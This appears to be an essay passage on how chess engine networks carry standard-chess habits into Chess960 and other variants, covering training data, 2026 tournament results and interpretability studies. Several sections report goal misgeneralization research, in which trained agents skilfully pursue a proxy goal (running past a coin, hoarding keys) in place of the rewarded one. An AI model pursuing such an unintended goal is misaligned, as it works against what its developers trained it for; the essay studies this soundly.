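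Shuffled games may even help an engine that can't play Chess960. Andrew Grant, the developer of Ethereal, shared his data with other programmers. In Birchfield's thread on engines trained for Chess960, he wrote that one of their engines, Weiss, had gained strength from such data despite not supporting the variant. A programmer in another discussion, *Does some of you change (or even discard) PST values*, used Chess960 for about 5% of the games that tuned his evaluation. This seemed to help in Chess960 and to be neutral or slightly positive in standard chess, though he hadn't tested it enough to be sure. The reason may be that shuffled games separate a piece's value from the squares it usually occupies, so the evaluation has to rely on more general features.

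### Stockfish 18 and its rivals

Stockfish's training data included shuffled positions at least until the end of 2022. Xu (2022), in *Dev Builds » 20221221-0614*, describes a network made by further training the one then in use. Its data combined the earlier DFRC mixture with new positions from Leela. About half of the DFRC mixture was filtered to remove positions where either of the two best moves was a capture.

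For Stockfish 18, the developers automated their multi-stage training so that they could repeat it. According to Stockfish's announcement, this makes it easier to train on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. The announcement also reports better play in Chess960 but doesn't mention shuffled training data. The improvement could therefore come from such data, new inputs that mark threatened pieces, or a better search.

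In 2026, Modern Times matched Stockfish 18 against nine other engines in *DFRC tournament (8 threads)*. Each engine played 306 games, with 2 minutes per game plus 1 second per move. Modern Times chose starting positions that gave White a clear advantage, and each pair of engines played them with both colours. Reckless 0.9.0 scored 64.2% and Stockfish 63.7%, a gap too small to show which is stronger. PlentyChess was third with 53.6% and Viridithas fourth with 51.5%.

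Jouni Uski then ran a 200-game Chess960 match, in which Stockfish won 10 games, lost 19 and drew 171. This puts Reckless about 16 Elo points ahead, which is within the 18-point margin of error. Stockfish had beaten Reckless in that year's standard championship final, so Reckless may be relatively better from shuffled positions, but the evidence is weak.

Neither event shows what the engines' networks trained on, so it's unclear from the rankings whether shuffled data gave Reckless, PlentyChess or Viridithas an advantage. More is known about Stormphrax, another engine in the tournament. *Stormphrax 1.0.0, implemented NNUE* (2023) describes a series of networks that began with random weights. The released network trained on DFRC games that its predecessor had played against itself. It made the engine much stronger in standard chess and especially in Chess960, though it also replaced a hand-written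 evaluation, as Dragon's network had.

Stormphrax 7.0.0 scored 46.1% in the 2026 tournament, about the same as four other engines, so its early start with shuffled games gave it no obvious advantage. But the network may have changed a lot in three years, and without a standard-chess tournament between the same versions, it's impossible to tell whether Stormphrax did better or worse in DFRC than its general strength would predict.

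## Whether a carried-over habit is a goal or a stored estimate

Stockfish's developers dealt with cornered bishops by subtracting a fixed amount from the evaluation. This worked, which suggests that the network had only misjudged what such a bishop is worth. Other habits may have other causes, and the cause affects whether more search or more training would remove the habit.

### Four explanations

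A carried-over habit may still be useful in the variant. The agent trained on self-capture chess never played standard chess, yet White castles on move four in its main line after 1. e4, so a standard network that castled there would be playing well.

The network may lack an input that indicates what has changed. Leela's older input format, for example, doesn't identify the castling rook, so a network that uses it can misjudge castling in Chess960 no matter how well it has learned the move.

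The network may store an outdated estimate of what wins. Stockfish's network, for example, had never trained on positions with a bishop stuck in a corner behind its own pawn. It still estimated who stood better in those positions, but it did so badly.

The habit may instead be a goal. Training might have left the search-free transformer with a preference for a pawn on d4 or c4 that no longer depends on whether the pawn helps it win. That would explain why it played d4 or c4 from most Chess960 starting positions, but an outdated estimate of how much these moves help would also explain it.

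A move without a purpose doesn't settle the matter, as the self-capture agent's needless queen captures show.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | More search | Corrected input | A little training on the new rules | A position where the habit loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still useful | Habit stays | No change | Habit stays | Network drops the habit there |
| Missing input | Helps once the missing fact affects the legal moves | Errors disappear, if the network has learned to use the input | Little change while the input is missing | Errors only where the missing fact matters |
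| Outdated estimate | Habit fades if the search reaches positions the network judges correctly | No change | Habit fades | Habit stays unless the network detects the loss |
| End in itself | Network pursues the habit more skilfully | No change | Habit may survive | Habit stays even if the network detects the loss |

Adding search distinguishes the last two explanations less clearly than the table suggests. Leela's search follows the variant's actual rules and counts checkmate as a loss for the mated side, whatever probability the policy gives the moves leading to it. The effect of a goal that existed only in the policy would therefore fade with more search, just as the effect of a bad estimate would. The goal's effect could persist only if the value output also overrated positions that show the habit.

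An outdated estimate can look like a goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans using one model of how its actions change the world and another of how good the results are. Improving the first model usually makes the system more competent, but if the second is biased, the system may only get better at reaching the wrong results. In a chess engine, the rules supply a perfect version of the first model and the evaluation serves as the second. An engine that overrates trapped bishops will therefore steer skilfully towards positions that contain them.

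Stockfish's developers ran two of these tests, longer thinking time and further training on shuffled positions, but they measured only overall playing strength, so their results don't show which habits faded. Nobody appears to have published a test of a corrected input, such as running a standard network in no-castling chess with its castling signals on and then off. Co and Konuganti selected atomic chess positions where standard habits lose, but they tested language models rather than chess networks.

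### Skilled pursuit of the wrong aim

AI safety researchers call a closely related problem goal misgeneralization. An agent in a new setting keeps the skills it learned in training but uses them for something other than what its training rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. One agent learned a platform game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

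Their game of keys and chests is a better parallel to castling. The agent needs a key to open each chest, but only opening chests earns a reward. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good policy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Collecting keys had become something like a goal in itself, as castling would if a network valued it apart from winning.

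Langosco and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent earns little reward and its behaviour looks more like the pursuit of some goal than like a fixed set of reactions. In a small grid world, they could calculate the probability that an agent was pursuing a goal. It was 99.99% for an agent that walked to where its target used to be, and only 7% for one that got stuck. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and chess is far larger than their grid.

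*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) broadens the definition to any kind of learning, including imitation, but also requires the system to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. The search-free transformer doesn't clearly meet this requirement in Horde. It played so badly that it may have lacked the skill to capture all of White's pieces, whatever its goal was.

Stalemate=win would be a better test. Suppose a standard network reached an ending where it could easily force stalemate but not mate, and it skilfully avoided stalemate. Its play would clearly be competent but aimed at the wrong result under the new rules. This would satisfy the definition, but it wouldn't show that avoiding stalemate was a goal in itself, because the network's value output might just be rating stalemate as a draw.

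### How much new training it takes

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) measured how often training has to include cases that expose the wrong goal. In one of its mazes, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in a share α of the training levels and rewards range from 0 to 1, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most α in average reward. Training that stops within ε of the best possible average can therefore leave this mistake in place if α ≤ ε.

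With ordinary training, the wrong goal persisted in two of the three environments until about 10% of the levels exposed it. In the third, about 1% was enough. The researchers also tried methods that favour levels with high regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible one. These methods usually needed fewer levels that exposed the wrong goal, and the most advanced version worked at every share tested, down to one level in 100,000. But that version calculated the best possible score exactly. When it estimated that score from experience instead, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests environment.

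For the cornered bishop, the share in standard chess is exactly zero, so no amount of standard training could have corrected the network. For a habit such as opening with d4 or c4, the only revealing cases would be shuffled positions in which both moves are clearly inferior. A regret-based method could look for such positions by comparing the network's moves with a deep Stockfish search.

A little new training may also leave old preferences in place. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects, such as a red cross, in mazes. Most of the agents then trained on a second object. After this second stage, they still favoured colours and shapes that had mattered in the first, even when those features were no longer part of the goal. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents relied more on that feature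 and learned less about the new one.

If chess networks behave similarly, further training on positions where d4 is often still good might strengthen the preference for d4 without teaching the network when to avoid it. This guess comes from a very different setting. The maze agents learned from rewards for reaching an object, and Brown and Young trained each agent only once.

### Learned values or copied behaviour

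The same maze experiment supplies an argument for treating learned preferences as values in their own right. After training, the researchers offered each agent pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never met. They gave every object a score and assumed that

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This is the Elo formula in different units, with objects in place of players. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the rest. The agents ranked unfamiliar objects largely consistently, although nothing in the training required them to.

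Some theorists would expect a trained habit to carry over. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay first posted in 2022, distinguishes systems that work out the best action each time, as a tree search does, from systems that have learned a mapping from situations to actions. A learned policy repeats and extends the behaviour that earned reward in training, rather than seeking reward when it acts. The essay connects this idea with shard theory, an account of the values that such training produces. On this view, a network's preference for castling is one of the things that training put into the weights, rather than a distorted version of an aim of winning, and the network may contain no deeper aim that the preference serves.

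The essay's distinction also supports the opposite conclusion, at least for a network that copies an engine. Mészáros and colleagues trained their transformer only to raise the probability of the move Stockfish chose. The transformer therefore predicts the result of Stockfish's search for high evaluations. When it plays d4 from a shuffled position, it may just be predicting badly, and it has no separate goal to misapply.

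I find no way around this reply on the transformer's behaviour alone.

A bad prediction is enough to explain the network's moves. This explanation is weaker for AlphaZero and Leela, because they learn from a search for moves likely to win and use such a search when they play.

Castling can be used to test whether a habit is a goal or a stored estimate. When castling is illegal, a network that valued having its king on g1 for its own sake should walk the king there, while one that had only learned to predict the castling move would not be especially likely to. But the retrained no-castling agent also walks its king to safety, so the test would need positions where g1 is dangerous.

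The essay allows for an intermediate case. A network might learn to search if that were the best way to predict the right answers, although a fixed number of processing steps makes a powerful search difficult. Whether chess networks do this is a question about their internal workings.

### Chess concepts inside a network

A network processes a position in layers, each of which passes numbers, called activations, to the next. Researchers can train a simple program, called a probe, to detect a concept from these numbers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues, using standard positions and 240 Chess960 positions that strong players had labelled with six concepts, such as control of the centre.

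Probes trained on standard positions did worse on Chess960. For knight outposts, which are secure advanced squares for a knight, one method's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. They describe the overall drop as 10–20%, but the falls in their detailed results range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points.

The conclusion is also stronger than the evidence supports. The same kind of probe, trained on Chess960 positions alone, reached 72.5% for knight outposts, hardly better than the probe from standard chess. The concept may be harder to detect in these positions, or 240 examples may be too few to train a good probe. Even an accurate probe would show only that the concept can be read from the activations, which doesn't establish that the network uses it to choose its move.

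The six concepts did not include king safety or castling. No published study appears to have traced a network's preference for castling to particular components, but this might be possible. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes Litman's work on Maia-3, a chess network with 5 million parameters. Litman found that a single attention head, a component that passes information between squares, has a distinctive role in suppressing aimless knight moves.

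### Look-ahead that the policy overrides

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that Leela's policy network looks ahead in some positions, even without the engine's search. The researchers slightly altered a position, for example by removing a piece, and copied the resulting activations, one square at a time, into the network's processing of the original position. Copying the activations for squares where later moves of the correct line would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs of look-ahead up to seven moves deep, though the look-ahead varied greatly with the position.

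A network that looks ahead could in principle detect that a habitual move loses. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied whether it would then drop the habit. They converted the activations after each layer of a 15-layer Leela network into move probabilities, as if the later layers had contributed nothing. In many tactical puzzles, the correct solution appeared in a middle or late layer and then disappeared from the final output. In the 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles they collected, the look-ahead still worked, but the network typically replaced a sacrifice or other forcing move with a quiet one.

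To find out why, Sandmann and colleagues measured how strongly each layer favoured concepts such as king safety:

Δc = Σ π(m) [c(after m) − c(before)]

Here π(m) is the probability of move m at that layer, and c is the concept's score in an old, hand-written Stockfish evaluation. Suppose a quiet move improves king safety by 20 points and a sacrifice reduces it by 40. A layer that gives them probabilities of 70% and 30% has a Δc of +2, and one that gives them 90% and 10% has a Δc of +14. In the actual network, the probabilities shifted over the late layers towards moves that kept the moving side's king safe and moves that reduced the opponent's threats.

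The researchers then used 10,000 ordinary positions to calculate the direction in which to shift the activations so that the network would respond less to the opponent's threats. They applied this shift just before the last layer. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that had not been used to choose the setting. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. Random shifts of the same kind helped much less.

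This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the mistakes. It is less clear that the change specifically uncovers solutions the network had already found, because the changed network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles tend to reward aggression, so a more aggressive network should do better on them generally. King safety also had a smaller effect than threats, raising the success rate to 90.9% at best.

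The network finds the solution from the input it has, so a missing input can't explain these mistakes. The preference for safety also has some use. In ordinary games, the full network is about 600 Elo points stronger than a version that stops one layer earlier, although the last layer does much more than make the play safer.

In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the policy preferred. So the network's estimate of who would win was usually right, but the policy didn't follow it. Langosco and colleagues found a similar split in their platform game. The part of the agent that estimated value gave its highest rating to standing at the final wall, but when the researchers made the wall passable, the part that chose actions sent the agent through it in all 114 cases.

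A different kind of stored estimate also explains this, even though it looks like a habit the policy pursues for its own sake. Leela's policy learns to predict which moves a search will visit, and safe moves are usually the right prediction. Sandmann and colleagues took the search used in Leela's training and ran it on the forgotten puzzles, where it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the policy towards the correct move.

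Search also corrected the mistakes quickly. With a single node, Leela plays the policy's first choice. It solved none of the forgotten puzzles this way, because the researchers had selected puzzles that it failed with one node. It found the correct first move in 53.7% of them with 8 nodes and in 99.1% with 2,048. This is what one would expect if the policy was wrong but the value output was mostly correct.

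All these puzzles come from standard chess, and the causal tests used one network. The same method could be applied to no-castling chess by comparing the network's value outputs after a standard developing move and after the king walk that the retrained agent prefers. If the king walk scored higher, the habit would be mainly in the policy. If the developing move scored higher, the evaluation itself would be wrong, which is harder for search to correct.
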